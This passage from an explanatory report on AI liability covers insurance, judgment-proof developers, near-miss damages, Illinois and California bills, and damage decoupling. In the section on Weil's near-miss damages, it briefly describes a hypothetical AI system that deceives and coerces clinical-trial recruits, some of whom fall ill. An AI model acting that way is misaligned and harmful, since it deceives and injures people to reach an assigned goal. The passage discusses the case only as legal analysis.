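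Suicide after long conversations with a chatbot is far harder to define. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, if a chatbot had 100 million American users, about 14,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if it influenced none of them. A fund that paid $250,000 for every death of a recent user would cost $3.5 billion a year, or $35 a user, and most of the money would go to families whose loss the chatbot had not caused. The autism petitions raised a milder version of the same problem.

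A narrower definition could require a transcript in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm within, say, 30 days of the injury. The family of the invented 16-year-old would qualify, and a developer whose levy depended on past claims against it would have a strong reason to train that behaviour out of its model, but no such reason to look for dangers that weren't on the list. The vaccine table didn't include shoulder injuries from badly placed injections until 2017, and these are now common claims. So a fund for listed AI harms would do least damage to safety research if victims of unlisted harms could still sue.

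When a fraud uses a cloned voice, the victim's loss is known exactly, but often nobody can tell whose model made the voice, or sometimes whether a model did. A levy on the whole industry could compensate these victims, who would get nothing in court, but the fund couldn't charge the developer responsible without knowing who it was. A fund that had collected only small levies would run out if AI caused harm on the scale of a nuclear accident, for which US law caps what operators owe.

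## Harm larger than the developer can pay for: insolvency and insurance

A very large accident could exhaust both the developer's money and a compensation fund, leaving victims with only part of their losses. The developer also has too little reason to prevent an accident of that size, because it can't lose more than it owns.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it may owe. Shavell analysed how this affects a company's behaviour in a 1986 article. An accident that does $10 billion of harm costs a company with $100 million in assets no more than one that does $100 million of harm, so the company gains nothing by making the larger accident less severe. It also undervalues precautions that make the larger accident less likely, because it would pay for only 1 percent of the harm.

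Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a powerful model in two ways. Both carry a 1 percent chance of disaster, but one disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it has, so it picks the release that earns more.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that companies take less care when they couldn't pay for the harm they cause. It also cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can help. Trout is less worried about the largest AI developers. Judging by their finances in mid-2025, he thought a sudden $20 billion bill could bankrupt many AI start-ups, possibly including OpenAI, but not Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. He also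 doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, because the race for market share matters more to them. However, some of the disasters that worry people would cost far more than the $20 billion he considers.

### A $200 billion catastrophe and a $5 billion developer

In Ramakrishnan's more detailed example, a catastrophe would do $200 billion of harm. The developer has $5 billion and can choose one of three safety programmes. The costs in the last two columns follow from his figures.

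| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Each percentage point of risk costs society $2 billion but the developer only $50 million. The developer therefore buys the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would save society another $1.6 billion. It would need more than $8 billion of its own for the advanced programme to be its cheapest choice, and more than $37.5 billion for the comprehensive one.

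The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out a small effect in the other direction. Money that a nearly bankrupt company spends on care is money victims can't collect later, which makes care slightly cheaper for the company. Here the saving is at most $250,000, too little to change the developer's choice.

### What negligence changes, and who goes unpaid

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better in such cases because a careful developer keeps its $5 billion. If courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, it costs the developer $50 million in total, while the basic programme still costs $60 million on average, so the developer buys the advanced one.

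The advantage depends on the developer trusting the court. If a jury might find the developer careless even with the advanced programme, the developer buys it only if it thinks the chance of being excused is above 60 percent. Ramakrishnan adds that a negligence rule lets a company's lawyers tell its leaders that better testing may save the company from ruin, an argument they can't make under strict liability.

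He also says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on his own figures the incentive is too weak. Even if courts excused only developers that bought the comprehensive programme, it would cost $200 million, while buying the basic programme and risking all its assets would cost the developer $60 million. The developer would therefore choose the basic programme, which is the cheapest, unless it had more than $30 billion in assets. That is only a little less than it would need under strict liability.

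Where negligence works, it does so by excusing developers who take enough care. If the catastrophe happens despite the advanced programme, the victims collect nothing, whereas under strict liability they would have shared $5 billion, or 2.5 cents for each dollar lost. Potential victims as a group still seem better off, because the chance of catastrophe halves and the expected unpaid loss falls from $1.95 billion to $1 billion. They are worse off under negligence when the harm is only slightly more than the developer can pay. If the catastrophe would do $6 billion of harm, the basic programme is best for society, and the developer already buys it under strict liability. Excusing careful developers would then make nobody safer and could cost the victims $5 billion.

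### Taking bigger risks when ruin is near

Ramakrishnan also warns that, between an accident and the verdict, a developer that expects to go bankrupt has little left to lose and may "gamble for resurrection" by taking risks that could earn enough to save it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has $5 billion and will soon owe $8 billion to the victims of an accident. If it keeps operating carefully, it earns $1 billion, the victims get $6 billion and the owners get nothing. If it rushes out a new model, it has a 1 in 5 chance of earning $10 billion and otherwise loses $4 billion. The owners keep $7 billion if the rushed release succeeds, so it is worth $1.4 billion to them on average. The victims' average payment falls from $6 billion to $2.4 billion, and the new model may injure other people.

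A negligence rule may reduce this temptation, because the developer might win its case and reckless conduct in the meantime could turn the jury against it. Ramakrishnan worries that AI companies are already racing and that one in financial trouble might race faster, though he gives no example of a developer doing this. A company's managers may also hold back because they would lose their jobs and reputations if the gamble failed.

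### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure against damages it would never pay, so a legislature that wants it insured has to require coverage. The insurer then pays victims what the company can't. It also charges a premium before any accident happens, and the company can't escape that cost through bankruptcy.

The effect of compulsory insurance on care depends on what the insurer can see. Suppose the developer in Ramakrishnan's example has to buy $20 billion of cover, which pays out before the developer has to use its own money. An insurer that knows which safety programme the developer has bought would charge the expected payout, which is $200 million with the basic programme, $100 million with the advanced one and $20 million with the comprehensive one. The developer's total costs become $260 million, $175 million and $225 million, so it buys the advanced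 programme. Victims of the catastrophe would share $25 billion instead of $5 billion.

If the insurer can't tell the programmes apart and charges everyone the same, the developer goes back to the basic programme. Victims still get their $25 billion, but the catastrophe is twice as likely.

When a developer could pay for an accident itself, insurance can weaken its incentive to prevent one. An uninsured developer would pay up to $10 million for a safeguard that cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. If insurance covers the whole loss and the premium never changes, the safeguard saves the developer nothing. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting customers, leaving them to pay part of each loss, and refusing to cover losses caused by gross carelessness.

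The amount of insurance a single company can buy is also limited, to about $20 billion according to Trout and around $10 billion according to Weil, who gave his figure in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Existing policies generally exclude acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure, so they wouldn't cover some of the worst AI scenarios. Trout (2026) wrote in January, in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't buy enough cover even for the lawsuits they already faced.

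Weil would have a regulator estimate the most harm a model could do and let the developer release it only with that much insurance. He prefers this to a simple yes or no from the government because a developer that dismisses the danger would still have to convince an insurer with its own money at stake. But insurers care about a danger only if their customer would have to pay for it. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group, which had suggested in a draft report that insurance could work without liability.

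### Whether insurers make their customers safer

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The government hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and charge less to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) that this mostly did not happen.

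Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires to assess companies' security. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, and still have old accounts without it. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same. Closer inspection would have annoyed customers, who could go to a competitor. Insurers also learned less from claims than the government had hoped, partly because the lawyers running breach investigations limited what investigators wrote down. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

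Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because some incidents go unreported, victims can't trace some misuse to AI, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They would rather have governments require reports, tests and audits.

Trout accepts much of this but thinks insurers can reduce harm where companies already had too little reason to be careful. His example is fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours. The owner gains little from that, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from the protection to every house. In the same way, an insurer that covered all five developers in the earlier example would gain the full $50 million from the safety research that none of them would pay for alone.

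His best evidence comes from nuclear power. Premiums in the 1970s implied that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000. Later experience showed the insurers were closer. They had very little data, but they stood to lose a great deal and inspected each plant.

Trout notes that cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in 2017, despite two enormous attacks that year. This shows that they could price the market as a whole, but not that their customers became safer, and Trout doesn't claim that they did. He says that insurers have recently begun scanning customers' systems continuously and agreeing on which defences to require. He argues that even crude premiums would discourage some risky activity, because they rise with a company's size. Trout now works for a company that sells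 AI insurance services, although he did the research before joining it.

The two sides mostly disagree about whether AI will meet the conditions that make insurance work. There are few enough frontier developers that an insurer could examine each one, as nuclear insurers do. But their technology changes about as fast as cyberattacks do, so past losses may be a poor guide to future ones. Trout's proposal is meant to make the market more like nuclear insurance. Developers would have to buy catastrophe cover from one specialist insurer, preferably a mutual, which is a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. They couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Trout and colleagues would add catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens.

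Premiums that rise after a bad test result can discourage developers from testing. An insurer avoids this problem only if it does the testing itself or refuses to cover untested models. Either way, plaintiffs could obtain the results unless the law kept them confidential.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, partly because electricity companies wouldn't build reactors without affordable insurance. The Act directs claims to the reactor's operator, makes it buy insurance and limits what the industry owes. Since January 2024, each large reactor site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, paid at no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16 billion. The operators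 owe nothing beyond that, but Congress has promised to review any such accident and take whatever action it considers necessary.

Critics call the cap a subsidy. In a hypothetical case where each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that causes $100 billion of harm, the expected harm would be $1 million per reactor per year, but the industry would pay only $160,000 of it. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $840,000, so nuclear power would look cheaper than it is.

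This objection is stronger for rich operators than for poor ones. If a utility owns $5 billion, bankruptcy already caps its liability at that amount, and the victims do better with the pool. Applying the same cap to AI developers would help the victims of a start-up, but it would also greatly benefit Google.

The operators' pool does little by itself to deter carelessness. An operator whose reactor melts down pays the same contribution per reactor as one that has never had an accident, much as a flat levy charges careful and careless AI developers the same amount. Operators have other reasons to be careful, including the risk of losing the plant and strict federal regulation. The separate insurers' pool that covers the sites also inspects them and adds surcharges for poor performance. But after inflation, that pool offers little more cover than it did in 1957, so insurers have shown only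 that they can price a small part of the risk.

The government once charged nuclear plant operators for its own guarantee as well. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could lower it by building a smaller reactor but not by running the reactor more safely.

Opinions differ on whether lawmakers should copy the Act for AI. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers alone bear strict, capped liability for AI catastrophes and be required to insure against it. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, replies that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to pay victims. He thinks regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not an advanced AI system, so developers need to fear having to pay the full cost.

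### Weil's damages for near misses

For harm that nobody could pay for, Weil proposes charging the developer for the risk when a smaller case reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and some fall ill and sue. The developer didn't want this behaviour and couldn't have been sure that the harm would be so limited. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe that the developer took.

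The size of the award depends on how often such cases occur. Suppose releasing a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, close to the figure US regulators use, the harm would be $10 trillion and the expected harm would be $1 billion. If one release in ten leads to a smaller case that reveals the risk, the developer has to pay an extra $10 billion in each case for its expected extra payment to equal the expected harm. Weil would reduce the award if preventing the smaller harm would do little to prevent the larger one.

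In this example there are 1,000 smaller cases for every catastrophe. If there were only ten, each award would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil acknowledges that his proposal fails if catastrophes come with little warning. He adds that the smaller cases don't have to happen, as long as developers expect them to.

US law seriously limits punitive damages. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that state courts have the power to drop the recklessness requirement. He told the AXRP podcast that he doesn't expect them to, but that a legislature could.

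### Early claimants, later victims and hidden near misses

If 300 people in the clinical trial each lost $100,000, their losses would total $30 million. Dividing another $10 billion among them would give each person about $33 million, more than 300 times the loss. Overpaying victims doesn't weaken deterrence, and it gives them a strong reason to investigate and sue. But it would also attract lawyers to cases that only look like near misses, and juries would have to tell those cases from real ones.

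Paying the first claimants more than their losses could leave too little for people injured later. If the developer had $15 billion before the award, it now has $5 billion. Suppose its next model injures 100,000 people, who also lose $100,000 each. Their losses total $10 billion, but they can collect only half. They could have collected everything if the first group had received only its losses. The award may also leave the developer so close to insolvency that it starts taking bigger risks. A law could avoid much of the unfairness by sending the punitive part of the award elsewhere, although the developer would be just as poor unless that money went to later victims.

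Such large awards would also make near misses more expensive to report. In the earlier example, a report raises the victims' chance of winning from 30 to 90 percent, so with $30 million at stake, reporting costs the developer $18 million on average. The extra $10 billion raises that cost to about $6 billion. If there is an even chance that the near miss would come to light anyway, reporting is cheaper only if the penalty for hiding it exceeds about $6 billion.

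Weil's rule would make candour like Anthropic's voluntary report of July 2026 far more expensive whenever someone had suffered a loss.

The rule would also discourage developers from estimating the danger. A jury needs some idea of how likely the catastrophe was, and plaintiffs could use an internal memo that put it at 1 in 10,000 as evidence. Courts could respond by assuming the worst about a developer that had made no estimate. Weil hopes researchers will develop ways for outsiders to measure the risk after an incident, which would make the developer's files less important. He raises another danger himself, that developers might eliminate the small harms that lead to lawsuits and leave the large risk untouched.

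Trout expects juries' estimates of the risk to vary widely and the message to developers to be so unclear that they might find good lawyers "a safer investment" than safety. Weil replies that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they are right on average. He adds that regulators who write detailed safety rules need to know more than juries do, since they have to judge both the size of the risk and how to reduce it.

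Trout would have the government cover catastrophic losses and charge developers a fee before each large training run, based on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, the survey would pay most for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. Trout would consider leaving out a developer's own estimate when setting its fee, because every developer has a reason to call its models safe. The government could charge the fee without waiting for someone to get hurt or a near miss to become public, but the fee does depend on experts outside the companies knowing enough about unreleased models to judge them.

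## Immunity in exchange for safety plans or regulatory approval

Compulsory insurance and large awards for near misses both raise what a developer expects to pay. Some legislators and companies have instead proposed lowering it with a liability shield, a statutory immunity from some claims, often on conditions such as publishing a safety plan. Haykel calls this "the carrot". In theory, a company with less to fear from its own documents will share more of them, which helps others prevent harm. But victims lose claims they would otherwise have had.

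How much victims lose depends on how strong the company's legal protection is. Full immunity bars the claim. From 1996 until lawmakers repealed the rule in 2023, people in Michigan generally couldn't sue a drug company over a drug that the FDA had approved, unless the company had deceived or bribed the agency. A presumption of reasonable care lets the victim sue, but the court assumes that the company was careful until the victim proves otherwise. The weakest protection bars only punitive damages, so victims can still recover their actual losses. New Jersey has such a rule for FDA-approved drugs, with an exception for companies that knowingly withheld information from the agency.

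That exception matters because punitive damages can discourage both testing and concealment. If the bar on punitive damages covers only companies that reported what they found, it removes the deterrent to testing but keeps the deterrent to concealment.

### What Illinois SB 3444 would have covered

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". It applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2026.

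A critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Under the bill's text, a weapon that injured three people would not have counted, although Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, lists weapons as a third kind of critical harm. A cyberattack that a human hacker directed step by step would not have counted either, however much damage it did.

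At $10 million a life, a developer whose model killed 99 people through carelessness could owe $990 million, but if the model killed one more, the developer would cross the threshold and owe nothing. In court, the developer would have a reason to prove that its model hurt more people, and the families would have a reason to prove that it hurt fewer.

The definition also didn't require the harm to come from a single incident. A developer facing a hundred separate suits over suicides could have argued that the suicides together counted as one critical harm, at least if a human would have committed a crime by encouraging each one. A court might well have rejected that argument.

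### What a developer had to do

The shield did not cover harm that a developer caused intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known or obvious serious danger. Victims of ordinary carelessness would therefore have lost their claims, as would anyone relying on strict liability. A developer that had never tested for the danger could have kept its immunity more easily.

The developer also had to publish two documents on its website:

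1. **A safety and security protocol.** This had to summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would count as dangerous, how it reduces the risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft, how it monitors released ones, and how it decides that a new model needs more testing. It also had to describe "whether and how" outsiders assess the risk, so a developer could apparently have answered that none do.
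2. **A transparency report.** This had to summarise the test results for the particular model and what the developer did about them.

The developer could redact trade secrets and proprietary information from both. To qualify for immunity, it had to follow its protocol before releasing the model but not afterwards, so a developer that promised to monitor its model and then stopped might have kept its protection. No agency would have judged whether the protocol was adequate.

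Developers could avoid even these requirements in several ways. A developer could skip both documents if it didn't reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency test its models. The agreement with the agency had to provide for access and evaluation, but the model didn't have to pass the evaluation. The Act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

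### OpenAI's support and the objections

OpenAI's representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, testified for the bill. She said a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules could cause friction without improving safety much, and that state laws work best when they lead towards a federal system (PPC Land, 2026). A spokesperson added that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. These reasons support a common reporting standard, but they don't justify taking away victims' claims.

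Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" and thought it would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. Lior told Munis that intent doesn't normally matter when a company does something highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggested compulsory insurance instead, which would push insurers to estimate how large the risks are.

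PPC Land contrasts SB 3444 with the Price-Anderson Act, whose insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The bill had no fund or insurance requirement, so people injured in a catastrophe would have had to rely on their own insurance or emergency aid.

Anthropic opposed the bill, which its head of state government relations called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It backed a rival bill, SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. That bill required developers to publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits, without shielding them from liability. The plan had to be good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if the developer carried it out, and developers could not deploy a model that posed such a risk.

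Anthropic's bill, SB 3261, served deterrence but would not have compensated anyone. Munis reports that it would make developers liable when a model harms a child, but the bill only let the attorney general collect civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation from chatbot providers and up to $1 million from large frontier developers. Families would still have had to sue under ordinary tort law.

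By April, Cunningham himself thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping relief from liability. OpenAI changed its position the next month, when Niedermeyer said in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (quoted in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). She explained that OpenAI had supported the bill for its other provisions, and that some people had taken its silence about the shield as an endorsement. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's earlier praise, since the shield was the bill's main provision. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee, and the official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists no committee vote.

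### What Illinois enacted

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, a revised form of SB 3261, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. This Illinois law, under which incident reports go to the state, doesn't change who can sue. Its duties, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, add to those under other law and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Penalties go into a fund run by the attorney general's office, so victims receive nothing from them.

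The enacted version is weaker than the bill Anthropic first backed. It drops the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, the requirement that a plan be good enough to prevent unreasonable risk, and the child-safety provisions. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer could therefore pass an audit by setting itself weak standards.

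The audits may still help victims. From 2028, a large developer must publish a redacted copy of each audit report and keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward. If an auditor finds that a developer departed from its own framework, a plaintiff has an independent account of the failure, which the developer could not have prevented by declining to investigate. This is nearly the opposite of SB 3444's bargain, because the developer must disclose and gets no immunity in return.

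### What a published plan is worth to the developer

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model could cause a $5 billion catastrophe and that its developer could pay any damages award. A thin safety plan costs $2 million and leaves a 2 percent chance of the catastrophe, so expected harm is $100 million. A serious plan costs $40 million and leaves a 1 percent chance, so expected harm is $50 million.

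With no shield, victims would prove negligence 90 percent of the time against a developer with the thin plan and 20 percent against one with the serious plan. Juries would also add punitive damages worth half the loss against the developer with the thin plan. A presumption of reasonable care would cut the victims' chances to 60 and 5 percent, respectively. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

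| Protection | Developer's cost, thin plan | Developer's cost, serious plan | Developer's choice | Expected harm | Harm left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 137 | 50 | Serious | 50 | 40 |
| No punitive damages | 92 | 50 | Serious | 50 | 40 |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 92 | 42.5 | Serious | 50 | 47.5 |
| Full immunity | 2 | 40 | Thin | 100 | 100 |

Full immunity for publishing either plan is worth $135 million to a developer with the thin plan and $10 million to one with the serious plan. The developer that has done less gets the larger reward because it faced more liability. Once immune, a developer gains nothing by spending the extra $38 million on the serious plan.

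SB 3444's exception for recklessness would have restored part of the incentive to buy the serious plan. The developer in this example would buy it if victims had more than about a 1 in 4 chance of proving that the thin plan was reckless. If the presumption were so strong that victims overcame it less than 27 percent of the time when the developer had the thin plan, the thin plan would again be the cheaper choice.

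The example also assumes that victims could win in court if the developer had no immunity. If they could never trace the catastrophe to the model, immunity would take little from them, and the public would at least learn something from a published plan. That may be the best argument for trading immunity for safety plans, but it is weak for harm on this scale. Governments would have far more resources to investigate than a private plaintiff, and would probably find out which model was involved.

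### Certification under California's SB 813

A legislature could have someone check a developer's precautions and make the shield depend on their quality. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Under a version from that spring, if someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, though the plaintiff could rebut the presumption. The bill didn't pass that year.

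This certification scheme improves on SB 3444 in two ways. A certifier that runs its own tests can find dangers the developer would rather not look for, and it can withdraw the certificate if the developer stops taking precautions. Victims also keep a way to sue.

If developers choose and pay their certifiers, a certifier that fails too many models may lose customers to a more lenient one. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's approval, for instance if the certifier lost its independence from the industry, but only after noticing the problem. An insurer loses its own money when a model it approved does damage, whereas a certifier loses at most its business. Requiring certifiers to pay part of the damages would reduce this difference, but it would also make certificates more expensive.

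Victims would need test results from the developer or its certifier to rebut the presumption. The presumption would be fairer to victims if it lapsed when either refused to hand over the results, a rule similar to the EU directive's.

### Brand-name and generic drugs

American drug law shows what happens when only some sellers of a product are immune. Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against the injection method the clinic used, and a jury agreed. Wyeth argued that federal law overrode her claim because the FDA had approved the label.

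In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three for Levine. A brand-name company can strengthen its warnings without waiting for the FDA's permission, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law. The majority also reasoned that drug companies know more about their products than the FDA does, especially after a drug goes on sale, and that lawsuits help uncover unknown dangers.

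Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court ruled five to four against two women who had taken generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, and developed a disorder that causes uncontrollable movements. Federal law requires a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label, so the makers could not have strengthened the warning on their own. The majority acknowledged that the result would make little sense to the women, who could have sued if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name version. In 2013 the Court also blocked claims that a generic drug's design was defective.

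Generics account for about nine in ten US prescriptions, so most patients injured by an inadequate warning have no claim against the company that made their pills. They pay for the injury themselves or through their health insurance. A few states let them sue the brand-name company that wrote the label, as California's Supreme Court did in its 2017 ruling against Novartis, but most courts have refused.

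This can discourage safety research. Suppose a $3 million study of a drug long off patent would reveal a side effect, and a new warning would then prevent $10 million in injuries. The brand-name company has 10 percent of the sales, so it would save at most $1 million in damages and doesn't do the study. The generic makers would save nothing. If the brand-name company were liable for every patient, it would save $10 million and pay for the study, but it might instead abandon a drug that earns it so little, as DuPont abandoned implants.

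Generic makers still have to report side effects they learn of, and the FDA can order studies and label changes. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 53 drugs that received the FDA's most serious type of warning between 2008 and early 2013, after generic versions were on sale. So important dangers do emerge late, when the brand-name company has less reason to look for them. But the count doesn't compare monitoring before and after *Mensing*, so we can't tell from it how much the ruling weakened monitoring. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers update their own warnings, which would probably have exposed them to lawsuits again, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

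Under the two rulings, liability depends on whether the company controls its product's warning. A frontier developer can change its model, safeguards and warnings whenever it likes, so it resembles Wyeth much more than a generic maker. That could change if developers needed federal permission. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If a developer couldn't alter an approved model without new approval, it could argue that, like the generic makers, it could not lawfully have done what the victim says it should have done. Congress could prevent this by stating that approval doesn't displace injury claims, or by letting developers add safeguards without prior approval.

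### Software licences and the secure-development safe harbour

Software companies have obtained much of the same protection without a statute. A typical licence provides the product "as is" and limits damages to the price the customer paid. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a building contractor bid $1.95 million too little on a project after preparing the bid with a program that had a known bug. Washington's Supreme Court enforced the licence, which limited the contractor's damages to the program's price. Claims outside the contract usually fail too, because the customer has lost only money.

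These disclaimers give software companies little legal reason to find their own bugs, and the company that uses the software pays when the bugs let hackers in. But the disclaimers have limits that matter for AI. US courts seldom enforce a limit on damages for bodily injury from consumer goods, and a licence can't bind someone who never accepted it, such as a hospital attacked with someone else's copy of a model. It is still unclear whether a chatbot counts as goods. *SB3368*, a bill proposed in the Illinois General Assembly, would settle the matter for some users by barring a chatbot's owner from disclaiming liability when harmful or misleading answers lead to bodily harm, including self-harm.

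The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed that Congress make software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, and stop those with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. In return, companies that followed good practices for secure development would have a safe harbour from liability. The proposed starting point for defining those practices was a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

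Unlike SB 3444, this plan would have created new claims before exempting anyone from them, so the safe harbour would have rewarded care. Its success would have depended on the standard, because a checklist that a company can satisfy on paper has the same weakness as a published safety plan. Congress never enacted the proposal. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled a Biden order that would have required federal software suppliers to submit evidence of their secure development practices.

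## Separating what victims receive from what developers pay, and protecting safety reports

A safe harbour lowers what a company expects to pay, and the people it injures usually give something up as a result. Legislators can also encourage safety research by changing who receives the money a developer pays, keeping some safety records away from juries, making developers pay more if they never looked for dangers, or requiring them to look.

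### Decoupling the payment from the award

In an ordinary lawsuit, the winner receives what the loser pays. Decoupling means making the two sums differ, with the state keeping the difference or making it up. Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, showed why this can save money. A victim sues only if the award is larger than the cost of suing, and that cost varies from person to person. Let x be the award, F(x) the share of victims who sue, y the company's payment and b its legal costs. The company then expects each accident to cost it

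F(x) × (y + b)

A court can raise y and lower x so that this figure stays the same. The company takes as much care as before, but fewer victims sue, and both sides spend less on lawyers.

Suppose that each accident causes $80,000 of harm, that victims' legal costs are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, and that the company spends $20,000 defending each suit.

| | Same sum for both | Decoupled |
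|---|---|---|
| Company pays | $80,000 | $140,000 |
| Victim receives | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Share of victims who sue | 80% | 50% |
| Company's expected cost per accident | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Both sides' legal costs per accident | $48,000 | $22,500 |
| Victims' average receipts per accident | $64,000 | $25,000 |
| State's average receipts per accident | 0 | $45,000 |

By Polinsky and Che's measure, the second system is better because it prevents the same accidents and saves $25,500 in legal costs per accident. They ignore who ends up with the money, since a payment only moves it from one person to another. Victims would disagree, because under the second system half of them get nothing, up from a fifth under the first, and the rest get $30,000 less than they lost.

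The same adjustment works from any starting point, so Polinsky and Che conclude that the defendant's payment should be as high as its wealth or fairness allows. Once the payment reaches that limit, the only way to deter more is to get more victims to sue. So for very large losses, the award should exceed the payment, and taxpayers should make up the difference. This would do little after a catastrophe, when nearly every victim already has reason to sue. It could help businesses that lose a lot to criminals using an AI model and would have to spend heavily to trace the losses to it. But Polinsky and Che warn that such a subsidy would also reward people for inventing injuries.

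Most cases settle, and settlements can weaken deterrence. In the 1991 model, the victim makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. A victim in the example could therefore demand at least the $140,000 that the company would pay at trial, which preserves deterrence. If the company makes the only offer instead, it can settle for about $50,000, because that is all the victim could win, and its incentive to be careful falls sharply. Polinsky and Che acknowledge this in a footnote.

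Choi and Sanchirico (2002), in *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?*, also object that a company facing a $140,000 loss will spend more on its defence than one facing an $80,000 loss. This makes each suit more expensive and deters some victims from suing. They cite research in which median lawyer hours were more than two and a half times as high in cases worth over $500,000 as in smaller ones. They find the argument for cutting the victim's award weakest when the stakes are high, the defendant is rich and juries often make mistakes. Suits against the largest AI developers seem likely to meet these conditions.

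### States that take a share of punitive damages

Some US states already give victims only part of the punitive damages that defendants pay. The Code of Georgia's *Punitive damages* (2024) section sends the state treasury 75 percent of any punitive award in a product liability case, after a deduction for legal costs. It also allows only one such award for each act or omission, however many people sue. If several Georgia families sued a developer over the same design decision, the first to win would collect a quarter of the punitive award, and the others could recover only their actual losses.

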